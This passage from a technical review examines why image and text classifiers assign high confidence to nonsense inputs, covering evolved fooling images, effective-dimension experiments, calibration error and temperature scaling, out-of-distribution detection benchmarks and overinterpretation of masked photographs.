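Many of the images repeated one element many times. When the researchers removed some of the copies, the confidence often fell a little, so the extra copies had been contributing to it. A fox has one pair of ears, so a network that had learned the overall structure of a fox should be less confident about an image with a dozen pairs. The researchers conclude that such networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features more than global structure.

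The search did worst on dogs and cats, which make up an unusually large part of ImageNet's classes. The researchers offer two explanations. The network may have learned these animals better because it had more training images of them. Or the difficulty may come from softmax, because an image that looks like one breed of small dog also raises the logits of similar breeds, which then take some of the probability. If the second explanation is right, adding closely related classes lowers the confidence of fooling images without making the network any better at recognizing nonsense.

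The evolved images also varied in how unrecognisable they were. Some resembled their class once a viewer knew the label, and a few, including those of a chain-link fence and a computer keyboard, were fairly good pictures. A university art museum accepted some of the evolved images in a selective competition. The directly encoded images for MNIST are clearer examples of nonsense because they looked like static.

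### Images that deceive several networks

If fooling images depended on accidents in one network's parameters, another network would be unlikely to give them the same label. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with CPPN images. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting parameters, evolved images on each and ran them through the other. They also exchanged images between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs but were trained on the same photographs.

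| Networks | Same top class | Same top class, both at least 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Two MNIST networks of the same design | 46.0% | 27.3% |
| Two ImageNet networks of the same design | 64.4% | 6.1% |
| GoogLeNet's images on AlexNet | 20.7% | not given |
| AlexNet's images on GoogLeNet | 17.3% | not given |

Chance agreement would be around 10% for digits and 0.1% for ImageNet, so much of what the search exploits comes from the data and the training method. But some of it is specific to one network, since the network on which the images evolved gave higher confidence to at least 92% of those that kept their label.

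Averaging several networks did not prevent the problem either. The researchers combined AlexNet, GoogLeNet and a close relative of AlexNet, using the mean of their probabilities as the score. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with at least 90% mean confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median over all classes was 65.2%. A mean of 90% requires at least 70% from each network, so all three were confidently wrong about those images.

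### Retraining with fooling images as a class

A natural response is to add an output class for nonsense and train the network on the images that fooled it. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with CPPN images. For MNIST, they added 6,000 fooling images as an eleventh class and trained a new network. They then evolved images against that network, added 1,000 of those to the class, and continued this way for 15 rounds.

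Each network learned to reject the fooling images in its training set, but the search found others that fooled it. By the last round, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, yet the search still produced unrecognisable images that the latest network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

On ImageNet, by contrast, retraining made the network less confident about fooling images. The researchers added 9,000 of these images as a 1,001st class, about seven times as many as in a normal class. When they evolved new images against the retrained network, the median confidence was 11.7%, down from 88.1%. Training without this imbalance in class size did not prevent fooling.

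To find out what the network had learned, the researchers gave it 70 PicBreeder pictures that people could recognise. It assigned 45 of them to the fooling class, so it had learned, at least in part, to recognise the visual style of CPPN pictures. The researchers' explanation for why the method worked on photographs but failed on handwritten digits is that this style is easy to tell apart from photographs but much harder to tell apart from digits, which also consist of simple strokes.

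On ImageNet, the same CPPN encoding produced both the extra training examples and the later attacks, so the lower median confidence doesn't show that the network would reject images made another way, such as by gradient ascent. The MNIST result is more informative about nonsense in general, because 20,000 examples were far too few to cover the nonsense images that even one encoding can produce.

### Following the gradient from noise

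Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, used gradient ascent from noise to test whether a network is robust. They argue that a robust network should either keep its confidence low throughout, because the image remains unlike anything in the training data, or become more confident only if the noise turns into something that looks like the class.

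They began with faint Gaussian noise and took 100 small steps towards each of the ten classes. They did this for three MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks, and two networks in each group had been trained to resist adversarial examples. All six networks labelled the final images with 100% confidence. Most of the images were meaningless, although a few digits were almost identifiable in those from one resistant MNIST network, and the images that the resistant CIFAR-10 networks labelled as ships had some blue near the corners.

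The same kind of search gave different results on a small network with three convolutional layers, which Galloway and colleagues trained on MNIST with very strong weight decay. The search produced images with plausible pen strokes, and the network's confidence in the examples they show was between 35% and 52%. Searching on a version whose weights could take only two values also produced digit-like images, with confidences from 46% to 78%.

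The low percentages are weak evidence by themselves. Weight decay shrinks the logits for all inputs, including real digits, and the search stopped after 100 steps even if confidence was still rising. The appearance of the images is better evidence, because shrinking all the logits by the same factor would not make static look like a digit. This small network appears to have relied on features that people would also use.

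The approach reduced accuracy on harder data. A similar network for CIFAR-10, trained with adversarial examples as well as weight decay, had a clean test accuracy of 56%. When the researchers retrained a large residual network with ten to a hundred times its usual weight decay, its accuracy did not exceed 30%.

Galloway and colleagues also suggest, based on the earlier fooling images, that such images can be found almost everywhere in the part of the space that the training data leave empty. Their experiments and those of Nguyen and colleagues are some evidence for this if it means that a search can reach a fooling image from almost any starting point. Neither set of experiments supports the claim that fooling images make up most of the space, because such images could lie near almost every starting point and still fill little of it.

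### Searching within random slices

A stricter test of reachability limits the directions in which the search can move. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, used this restriction to measure the regions of input space that a network assigns to each class. The region for class $k$ is the set of all inputs for which the network gives class $k$ a probability above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.

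They start from a training photograph $X_0$ that belongs to some other class and choose $d$ random directions at right angles to each other. Each direction $m_i$ is a pattern of static, and the search may only add these patterns in different strengths:

$$X(\theta) = X_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \theta_i\, m_i .$$

The search can reach only images in a random $d$-dimensional slice of the input space. Within that slice, an optimiser adjusts the strengths $\theta_i$ to make the probability of class $k$ as high as possible. For CIFAR-10, $d$ can range from 1 to 3,072, the number of values in an image. The researchers repeat the search with ten random slices at each value of $d$, fit a curve to the probabilities reached, and record the value $d^*$ at which the curve crosses 50%.

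The method relies on a rule from geometry. Two flat sets placed at random in $D$ dimensions meet if their dimensions add up to at least $D$. In three-dimensional space, a random line meets an endless flat sheet because 1 and 2 add up to 3, but two random lines practically never meet because their dimensions add up to only 2. If slices of dimension $d^*$ are just large enough to meet a region reliably, the region behaves like a flat set of dimension $D - d^*$, which is called its effective dimension.

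For a 20-layer residual network with more than 90% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, the effective dimension exceeded 3,000 for all ten classes. Fewer than 72 random patterns of static were therefore enough to turn a photograph of one class into an image that the network assigned to any other. A different kind of network, a vision transformer with more than 97% accuracy, also had regions of very high dimension. Retraining the residual network from different random parameters gave consistent values.

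The added patterns cannot form a picture of the new class, because a random 72-dimensional slice of the 3,072-dimensional input space contains, on average, only about 2% (72/3,072) of the variation in any picture fixed in advance. If the search changes the classifier's label from dog to truck, it does so by adding static that happens to raise the truck logit.

The final image counts as nonsense only if the search adds enough static to hide the dog. If the dog is still visible, the image is an adversarial example. Fort and colleagues define the regions over all real-valued inputs, so some of the images may have pixel values outside the permitted range. They found that the kind of starting image had no effect on their results, which suggests that starting from noise would give similar dimensions.

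Most of the figures use the 50% threshold, which guarantees that the class has the highest probability but is much lower than the 99.99% in the evolutionary experiments.

### Better networks have larger effective dimensions

Fort and colleagues found that more training data made a network's confidence less confined to realistic images. They trained networks on between 250 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, each until it classified all of its training images correctly. The effective dimension of the high-confidence regions rose with the size of the training set, from far below 3,072 to close to it, and rose again when they added altered copies of the images. Wider networks also had higher effective dimensions.

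Networks trained on shuffled labels had lower dimensions than those trained on real ones. A network can memorise shuffled labels, but they give it no pattern to generalise. This suggests that a network's regions are easy to reach partly because of the learning that makes it accurate. To recognise new photographs of trucks, the network must extend the truck region well beyond the training examples, and nothing in the loss stops that region from covering static too. Fort and colleagues offer the related hypothesis that additional training images join small separate regions into larger ones.

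Higher dimension was also correlated with better accuracy on noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs. The researchers tested residual networks of 11 widths, each trained from 15 random starting points, but limited the noise test to two classes because it required so much computation. Width may account for some of the correlation, since wider networks had higher dimensions and could also have been more robust for other reasons.

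During a single training run, the dimension of the confident regions dropped after a short period of training, making them very hard to find, and rose again towards the end. The researchers leave the cause open. The late growth is compatible with the tendency of the loss to keep enlarging the logits once the training images are correctly classified, since larger logits move more inputs over any fixed threshold.

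Ensembles were the exception, because averaging the probabilities of several independently trained networks improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. For small ensembles, the slice size needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks, as expected if the networks' regions lay in unrelated positions and the search had to reach all of them at once. For example, if one network requires 50 random directions, three require about 150.

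That still leaves an effective dimension of more than 2,900, so an ensemble makes the search harder but does not come close to preventing it. This is consistent with the earlier result for three ImageNet networks, where evolutionary search still found fooling images for hundreds of classes.

### Why a high dimension does not imply a large share

An effective dimension above 3,000 out of 3,072 doesn't show that the confident regions fill nearly the whole space. A set that was literally 3,000-dimensional would have zero volume in the 3,072-dimensional space, just as a sheet of paper with no thickness would have zero volume in three dimensions.

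Each region where the network gives a class more than 50% actually has all 3,072 dimensions in the ordinary geometric sense, however small it is. This is because the network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so if one image gets more than 50%, every sufficiently similar image does too. A cube half as wide as the input space in every direction also has all 3,072 dimensions but fills only one part in $10^{925}$ of the space.

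Effective dimension measures how much of the view from the starting image a region takes up. Imagine a sphere of radius 1 around $X_0$ and project every point of the region onto it. For the resulting set $S$, the Gaussian width is

$$w(S) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\left[\max_{x \in S}\; g \cdot x\right],$$

where $g$ is a vector of $D$ independent values from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $x$ is measured from $X_0$. The effective dimension is $w(S)^2$. A single distant point has a value near 0, and the whole sphere has a value near $D$. The projection discards all information about distance, so a small region nearby can score as high as a vast one far away.

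Fort and colleagues connect this width to their slices through a result called Gordon's escape theorem. It gives a lower bound on the probability that a random slice misses $S$:

$$\Pr(\text{miss}) \ge 1 - \frac{7}{2}\, e^{-\left(\sqrt{D-d}\, -\, w(S)\right)^2/18}.$$

The bound is approximate for large $D - d$ and applies only while $w(S)$ is below $\sqrt{D-d}$. If a region in the CIFAR-10 space had an effective dimension of 2,000, a slice of 100 dimensions would miss it at least 98% of the time. But for an effective dimension of 3,000, the right-hand side is negative at every slice size where the theorem applies, so the theorem gives no guarantee. In the range found in the experiments, the conversion from slice size to effective dimension relies on the analogy with flat sets. The researchers checked that analogy by simulation for flat sets themselves, and it held well.

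The linear classifier from the section on mathematical arguments shows that a high-dimensional set of inputs can still be a tiny share of the input space. When the classifier's weights average zero, its logit on uniform noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.32. More than 90% confidence in one particular class requires a logit above 2.2, which is 6.9 standard deviations above the mean. Only about three noise images in a trillion exceed that threshold.

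The region of confident inputs is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and a random line of unlimited length almost always crosses that boundary, so the slice method gives the region an effective dimension of at least 3,071. Keeping the pixels valid lowers this only slightly. Starting from plain grey, a random slice of 60 dimensions can reach a logit of 2.2 with a root-mean-square change of about 0.26 per value, which leaves roughly 95% of the values within the permitted range. That would still suggest an effective dimension of about 3,000, even though the region contains almost none of the space.

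This doesn't show that the regions of real networks are small. In the count of all 5 by 5 images, one network was confident about most of its input space, and a region that large would also be easy to reach. Slice experiments give the same result for a small region that is easy to reach as for a large one. Their findings about reachability still hold, and so do the comparisons between networks, if a higher dimension is read as "easier to reach" and not as "larger".

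### Comparing the regions with natural images

To put their figures in context, Fort and colleagues calculated three measures of dimension for the photographs in each CIFAR-10 class. About 98 principal components (the directions along which the images vary most) accounted for 90% of the variance. The effective dimension was about 4.5. The participation ratio, which estimates how many directions share the variance, was about 260. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component, it is defined as

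$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

With these usual definitions, the first and last figures cannot both be right. If 98 components hold 90% of the variance, the participation ratio is at most $98/0.9^2$, or about 121. Either the researchers calculated one of the figures differently or one is wrong, so the 260 is a poor basis for comparison.

The effective dimension of 4.5 describes only a collection of photographs, not everything people would recognise. This limits its comparison with 3,000, even though that comparison seems the fairest because both numbers are the same kind of quantity. The Gaussian width of $N$ points on a unit sphere is at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, and the effective dimension is its square. For the 5,000 training photographs in each CIFAR-10 class, the effective dimension therefore could not exceed about 17, whatever the photographs showed.

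People also recognise photographs with noise added. Suppose they recognise every version of a cat photograph within 8 units of the original in pixel space, and that a photograph of a dog lies 20 units from the original. The recognisable versions of the cat form a ball whose effective dimension, measured from the dog photograph, is about $3{,}072 \times (8/20)^2 \approx 490$. A single photograph and its noisy versions would then have an effective dimension a hundred times higher than the whole collection did. A gap between 490 and 3,000 would still be large, but it can't be read as a ratio of volumes, and its size depends heavily on how much noise people tolerate.

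It is also difficult to estimate the dimension of a confident region by starting gradient ascent from many noise images and calculating the participation ratio of the confident results. Uniform noise varies equally along all 3,072 directions, so its own participation ratio is 3,072 before the search begins.

In the linear example, shifting each value of a noise image by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the confidence to about 99%. The shift is the same for every image, so the images vary exactly as they did before, apart from the few values that reach the edge of the permitted range. The participation ratio of the confident images is still close to 3,072, although only about three in a trillion noise images fall in the region they occupy. If every search began from the same grey image instead, gradient ascent would return the same result each time, even though the network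 and its confident region would be unchanged.

The effect is less exact in deep networks, where a search can move different starting images in different directions. It is still strong when the search moves an image much less than the distance between two random starting images. For CIFAR-10 that distance is about 23 units, while the shift in the linear example is 5.5. Starting from several kinds of image would show how much of the estimate depends on the starting point. A method that keeps moving within the region until its starting point no longer matters would give a better sample.

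## Tests of calibration and OOD detection with real images

Most inputs that reach a working classifier come from cameras and scanners, not from random number generators or search algorithms. How far anyone can trust its confidence depends on the mix it receives. Take a classifier that gives every real photograph 95% confidence and labels 95% of them correctly, so it is perfectly calibrated on photographs. Now add nonsense inputs until they make up a fraction $q$ of the total, and suppose they get 95% confidence too. Nonsense has no correct label, so accuracy falls to $0.95\,(1-q)$:

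| Share of nonsense, $q$ | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1% | 95% | 94.05% |
| 20% | 95% | 76% |
| 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
| 100% | 95% | 0% |

The network is the same in every row. With 1% nonsense, few users would notice the difference. With inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space, $q$ is practically 1 and the same network is wrong every time. A claim that a network is calibrated is therefore incomplete until it names a distribution. (If nonsense gets varying confidence, $q$ is its share among the inputs at the confidence level in question.)

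In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then tested them on sequences from those ten and from 60 others. The 60 others are real bacteria, but none of the classifiers' labels is correct for them. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct. If 95% of that classifier's confident answers about known bacteria were correct, then at least 31% of all its confident answers were about unknown bacteria, or at least 23% if only 85% were correct.

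### Expected calibration error and temperature scaling

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort $n$ labelled inputs into $M$ bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of inputs $|B_m|$ in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

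Suppose a classifier has 95% confidence and 90% accuracy on 600 images, and 70% confidence and 75% accuracy on another 400. Both gaps are five points, so the ECE is 5%, even though overall confidence (85%) is only one point above overall accuracy (84%). A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a classifier could ignore its input, always return the class frequencies, and be perfectly calibrated.

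Guo and colleagues found that networks in 2017 typically had ECEs between 4% and 10%. They reduced most of these errors with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant $T$. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it, but the top class stays the same. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on a validation set of labelled examples kept out of training. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, and from 5.5% to 1.9% for a 152-layer one on ImageNet.

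Guo and colleagues assume that the validation and test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Inputs from other distributions don't affect $T$, so it may not suit them. For example, no one temperature suits both digits and static in the network for zeros and ones that Liu and colleagues sampled. Its most extreme logit for a test digit was −20, while most static apparently got about −55. Lowering the confidence on static to 90% would require a temperature of 25. At that temperature, no test digit could get more than 69% confidence, far below the network's accuracy.

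### Calibration on changed images

Ovadia and colleagues measured how well a fitted temperature calibrates a network when the images are distorted. They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then tested each on 80 distorted versions of its test set (16 kinds of distortion at five strengths). The table gives the median ECE over these versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

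| Method | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 upper quartile | ImageNet median | ImageNet upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to bring the expected calibration error (ECE) of several networks below 1% on undistorted CIFAR-10 photographs. On distorted photographs, temperature scaling was still better than no correction, but ECE rose sharply as the distortion got stronger.

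These figures don't cover nonsense, because a blurred photograph of a dog still has a correct label. For inputs with no correct label, Ovadia and colleagues measured confidence alone. With most of their methods, a digit classifier was highly confident about pictures of letters. For the CIFAR-10 network, temperature scaling gave the lowest confidence on house numbers of any method, but this was a side effect of using a temperature above 1, which lowers confidence on every input.

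*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that the newer designs of the time, such as vision transformers, were better calibrated and less sensitive to changed images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older ImageNet designs with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, and found that the newer ones were underconfident rather than overconfident on ordinary test photographs. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, so its average confidence was about 77% if it was underconfident throughout. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had an ECE of 3.8%.

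The newer networks' ECE fell on distorted photographs. Distortion lowers accuracy more than confidence, so an underconfident network first becomes better calibrated and then, with more distortion, overconfident. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, the newer networks' ECE also fell, by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older networks' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1.

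This adds a risk to temperature scaling. On ordinary photographs, it reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%. But correcting underconfidence requires a temperature below 1, which raises confidence on every input, so underconfidence no longer offsets the effect of distortion. EVA's ECE was 1.8 points higher with temperature scaling than without it at the second-highest strength of distortion, and 3.4 points higher at the highest. A temperature below 1 also raises confidence on static, so calibrating an underconfident network on real photographs makes it more confident about nonsense, even if every measurement on real photographs improves.

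The newer networks' advantage didn't carry over to medical images. After Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks on photographs of skin lesions, calibration error rose along with classification error for all the designs they tested, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from extensive training on similar photographs, not from the designs.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested their calibration under changes that happen in practice, such as new scanners, new tissue stains and photographs from other places. Models that started from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both ordinary and changed images.

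For single networks, the most effective step was to add a few images unrelated to the task to the data used to fit the correction. These were photographs of textures, which look nothing like the X-rays or tissue samples in some of the tasks. They can still improve calibration on X-rays from a new scanner, which suggests that the correction fitted without them was too specific to familiar images. However, improving calibration on changed images often made it worse on ordinary ones, as one would expect when the same correction is applied to both.

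Calibration results from 2026 vary widely. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested foundation models for satellite images. One had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 40.0% on cloudy images, and temperature scaling fitted on clear images did not help (40.3%). A vision-language model in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) had an average ECE of 4.4% over ten datasets it had not been trained on. It classified images by comparing them with the names of the classes, and was right about 74% of the time. Its highest ECE, about 9%, was also on satellite images.

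No single figure describes how well image models of 2026 are calibrated. Not all of them still show the general overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found, but large calibration errors still occur on images unlike those that engineers used to fit the correction. These ECEs all come from images that have a correct label, so none of them measures calibration on nonsense inputs.

### How OOD detection is scored

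An OOD detector needs only a score that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and the score doesn't have to be a calibrated probability. Besides the AUROC, researchers report FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better, and a detector that scores inputs at random has an FPR95 of 95%.

FPR95 can be used to calculate how much a detector helps with the mixture at the start of this section. If one input in ten is unfamiliar, unfamiliar inputs make up 6.6% of the inputs a detector accepts when its FPR95 is 60.9%, and 0.2% when its FPR95 is 1.55%. Recent results include both FPR95 values.

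Most tests use OpenOOD, a standard collection of datasets and scoring rules. It divides its datasets into near-OOD sets, which contain images similar to the training images but from unseen classes, and far-OOD sets, which differ greatly in content or style (*Towards Open World Detection*, 2025). For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the current version uses CIFAR-100 and small ImageNet photographs as near-OOD data, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD data (*AOE*, 2026).

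*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents a detector built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) measures how far an input is from one that the classifier would label differently.

| Detector | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | CIFAR-10 | MNIST digits (far) | 100.0% | 0.0% |
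| CLIP-based | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 91.8% | 37.3% |
| CLIP-based | ImageNet | Textures (far) | 96.7% | 18.2% |
| CLIP-based | ImageNet | NINCO (near) | 84.2% | 60.9% |
| Counterfactual distance | 200 ImageNet classes | OpenImage-O (far) | 99.6% | 1.55% |
| Counterfactual distance | 200 ImageNet classes | SSB-hard (near) | 80.6% | not given |

Far-OOD images are much easier to detect than near-OOD images, but this doesn't establish that static, which resembles real photographs even less, is easier still.

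### Why a few foreign datasets cannot stand for the input space

The trend might not continue, because a detector can separate two datasets by any difference between them. For example, a rule that rejects mostly black images would separate MNIST digits from nearly all CIFAR-10 photographs, but it would accept all uniform static. In a less artificial example, Liu and colleagues' network for zeros and ones was apparently more confident about static than about any digit.

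The main problem is that photographs of textures and house numbers are not a random sample of the input space, so adding more of them won't help. Even if an FPR95 of 1.55% held over the whole space, it would be far too high, because real images are extremely rare there.

Results on one test set of real photographs often don't hold on another. In *RankOOD* (2025), a detector called G-ODIN had the best far-OOD results for CIFAR-100 but the worst near-OOD results for every training set. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes several existing methods as strongly biased towards particular datasets. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examined how much detection depends on training by testing 21 methods on 56 networks with the same architecture. Its test images included near-OOD, far-OOD, "extreme" and "synthetic" ones.

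Some out-of-distribution test sets also contain images of the classes that the classifier was trained on. *ClusterMine* (2025) estimates that about 60% of the content of Places, a common test set of scenes, overlaps with those classes. A detector earns a high score on Places partly by rejecting images that it should accept. Of the six methods that *ClusterMine* compares, the one with the highest AUROC on Places had the lowest on NINCOv2, a test set assembled by hand to avoid such overlap.

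### Extrapolation and shared features

Softmax confidence achieves AUROCs from 75% to 99% on such tests. Pearce and colleagues investigated why it works this well and what causes its failures. They trained an 18-layer residual network on each of five datasets, using the other four as OOD data each time.

Pearce and colleagues compare two scores computed from the same final-layer activations. The first is the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over several classes, so it flags only inputs whose activations lie near a boundary between classes. An input whose activations lie far from every boundary gets high confidence, even if no training image produced activations nearby. They call this extrapolation.

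The second score estimates how densely the training images fill each part of the activation space, without using the boundaries, and flags any input that falls in a sparse part. This catches the extrapolated inputs, so the gain in AUROC from the first score to the second measures how much extrapolation had impaired detection.

No score based on the final layer can distinguish an unfamiliar image from a real one with the same activations, so the second score still fails in those cases. Pearce and colleagues attribute the rest of the shortfall from 100% to such shared features.

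| Training data | AUROC from entropy | Points lost to extrapolation | Points lost to shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 88.7% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

(The paper prints 0.7 for shared features on CIFAR-10, but its other figures require 10.7.)

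Extrapolation did more harm on the two simple greyscale datasets, while shared features did far more harm on the three colour ones, a difference the averages hide. Li and colleagues' network failed to detect dogs in the same way, because it lacked features that its own classes didn't require. A network may lack more such features when the images are more varied.

The division between the two causes is approximate. The 4.2 points include some loss from ambiguous training images, which are hard to distinguish from unfamiliar ones by entropy because the classifier is rightly unsure about them. The 7.4 points include any loss from error in the density estimate, since a better estimate might have detected more unfamiliar images.

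The diagnosis also may not apply to static, meaning images drawn uniformly from the input space. Hein and colleagues' theorem about ReLU networks concerns extrapolation, and Pearce and colleagues' results suggest that extrapolation is the smaller problem with colour photographs from other datasets. Static contains none of the objects in those photographs, so shared features may matter less for it and extrapolation more. Scoring static in both ways would show whether this is true of a given network.

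In a second test, Pearce and colleagues used a network pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on one of five specialised datasets: satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers and beans. The average AUROC was 99.5% with entropy and 100.0% with the density score. They credit the pretraining, which gives a network more varied features. That is plausible, but the test also used a different network design and datasets that are easier to tell apart than CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the gain from pretraining alone remains unknown.

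Even if the final layer discards the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images, earlier layers may still contain it. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) compares activations from several layers with the typical pattern for the predicted class. An image with typical activations in the final layer but unusual ones in earlier layers would then get a low score.

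### Confident answers from 5% of a photograph

OOD tests use unfamiliar images, but Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) made nonsense inputs from familiar ones in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They started with a CIFAR-10 photograph and repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal reduced the network's confidence least, until only 5% of the pixels (about 51 of 1,024) remained. They replaced each masked pixel with the dataset's average value.

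Four people classified 100 of the resulting images with 19.2% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. An 18-layer residual network was on average 1.6 percentage points more confident about the remaining pixels than about the full photographs. The first three rows of the table show its accuracy, and the last two rows are for networks of the same design trained on only 5% of each photograph.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
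|---|---|---|
| Full photographs | Full photographs | 95.2% |
| Full photographs | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Full photographs | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

The selection is a search, like those of Nguyen and colleagues, but it can only remove information. It therefore shows that nearly every CIFAR-10 photograph contains nonsense that gets a confident answer, but not that masked photographs in general do. When the pixels were chosen at random, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to chance.

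Carter and colleagues call the behaviour overinterpretation and trace it to the data. Incidental details in a collection of photographs can predict the label. Suppose each of three details, such as blue pixels along the upper edge, is 12 times as common in photographs of aeroplanes as in other photographs. If the details occur independently within each group and there are ten equally common classes, one detail makes an aeroplane 57% likely, two make it 94% likely and all three make it 99.5% likely. High confidence based on these odds is justified for photographs from the collection. But a network that has learned the odds will be just as confident when someone masks the aeroplane and leaves the details. The training data contain no such image, so the loss never penalises that answer.

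The main evidence that CIFAR-10 contains such patterns is the fourth row of the table, where a new network trained on only the selected pixels did as well as one trained on full photographs. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a network that had seen the whole photograph chose those pixels. There are more than $10^{86}$ ways to choose 51 positions out of 1,024, so the positions alone could reveal which class the first network had predicted, and the second network may have learned to infer that class from them.

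The last row avoids this problem because its pixels were chosen at random. Networks trained on random pixels still got 51.3% right, about five times the rate of guessing. Scattered pixels do predict the label in this dataset, though the 95% figure may overstate how well.

Carter and colleagues found similar behaviour on ImageNet. A standard network needed, on average, only 9% of a photograph's pixels to reach 90% confidence. Those pixels were often near the border, away from the object, and in some photographs of traffic lights and street signs they were in the sky.

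In MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, Carter calls overinterpretation "a dataset problem". That is part of the explanation, but the network matters too. When Carter and colleagues selected pixels using one residual network, that network classified them with 94.8% accuracy, but another of the same design, trained on the same photographs, reached only 25.8%. The data contain many patterns that predict the label, and each training run produces a network that relies on different ones. Flaws in the data also can't explain why a network would be confident about uniform static, which lacks patterns such as sky along the upper edge.

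### What confident nonsense implies for deployed models

If a model is confident about nonsense, its high confidence doesn't show that an input belongs to any of its classes. This matters most where software acts on confident answers without review, because $q$ then directly determines how many of those actions rest on meaningless or unfamiliar inputs. A clinic that checks every scan before classifying it may have a $q$ near zero, in which case the flaw does almost no harm.

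When the clinic buys a new scanner, the new scans will resemble the old ones and, unlike static, have correct labels. A network could do well or badly on them whether it is confident or unsure about all static. High confidence on nonsense inputs isn't a dependable warning sign of poor performance on real images. In Fort and colleagues' experiments, the networks whose confident regions were easiest to reach from an unrelated photograph also tended to be more accurate on corrupted photographs.

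A system that rejects more unfamiliar inputs can be less robust, because it may also reject familiar objects that look slightly different. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) tests for this with full-spectrum detection, which counts corrupted photographs and artistic renditions of known classes as in-distribution and penalizes a detector for rejecting them.

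The connection is closer when nonsense and real images share a misleading detail. Carter and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which dermatologists tend to place beside lesions they already suspect. Such a classifier could be confident about a picture of little more than a ruler and could miss a cancer photographed without one. Searching for the smallest part of an image that keeps the confidence high might expose both faults before the system is used. MIT EECS suggests the same check for a self-driving car's recognition of stop signs. If the smallest sufficient part turns out to be a tree branch, the car may stop where there is no sign.

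## Studies of language models and deployed systems

Researchers measure a text model's confidence in three ways. A text classifier, such as the film-review model that Liu and colleagues sampled, returns a softmax probability for each label, as an image classifier does. A model that writes its answers returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step, and researchers calculate a confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. They can also prompt the model to write its confidence as a number or phrase.

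A classifier's probabilities must sum to 1 over its labels, so it cannot reject an input. A chatbot's token probabilities must sum to 1 over its whole vocabulary, which is enough to write "I don't understand the question". If it gives that reply to gibberish with 99% probability, it is both confident and right. The closed-set explanation for confident nonsense therefore doesn't apply to free-form answers. It does apply when researchers compare only the letters A to D of a multiple-choice question and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, because the top letter then gets at least 25% whatever the question was. Stated confidences don't have to sum to 1, so a model can claim to be 90% sure of each of four incompatible answers.

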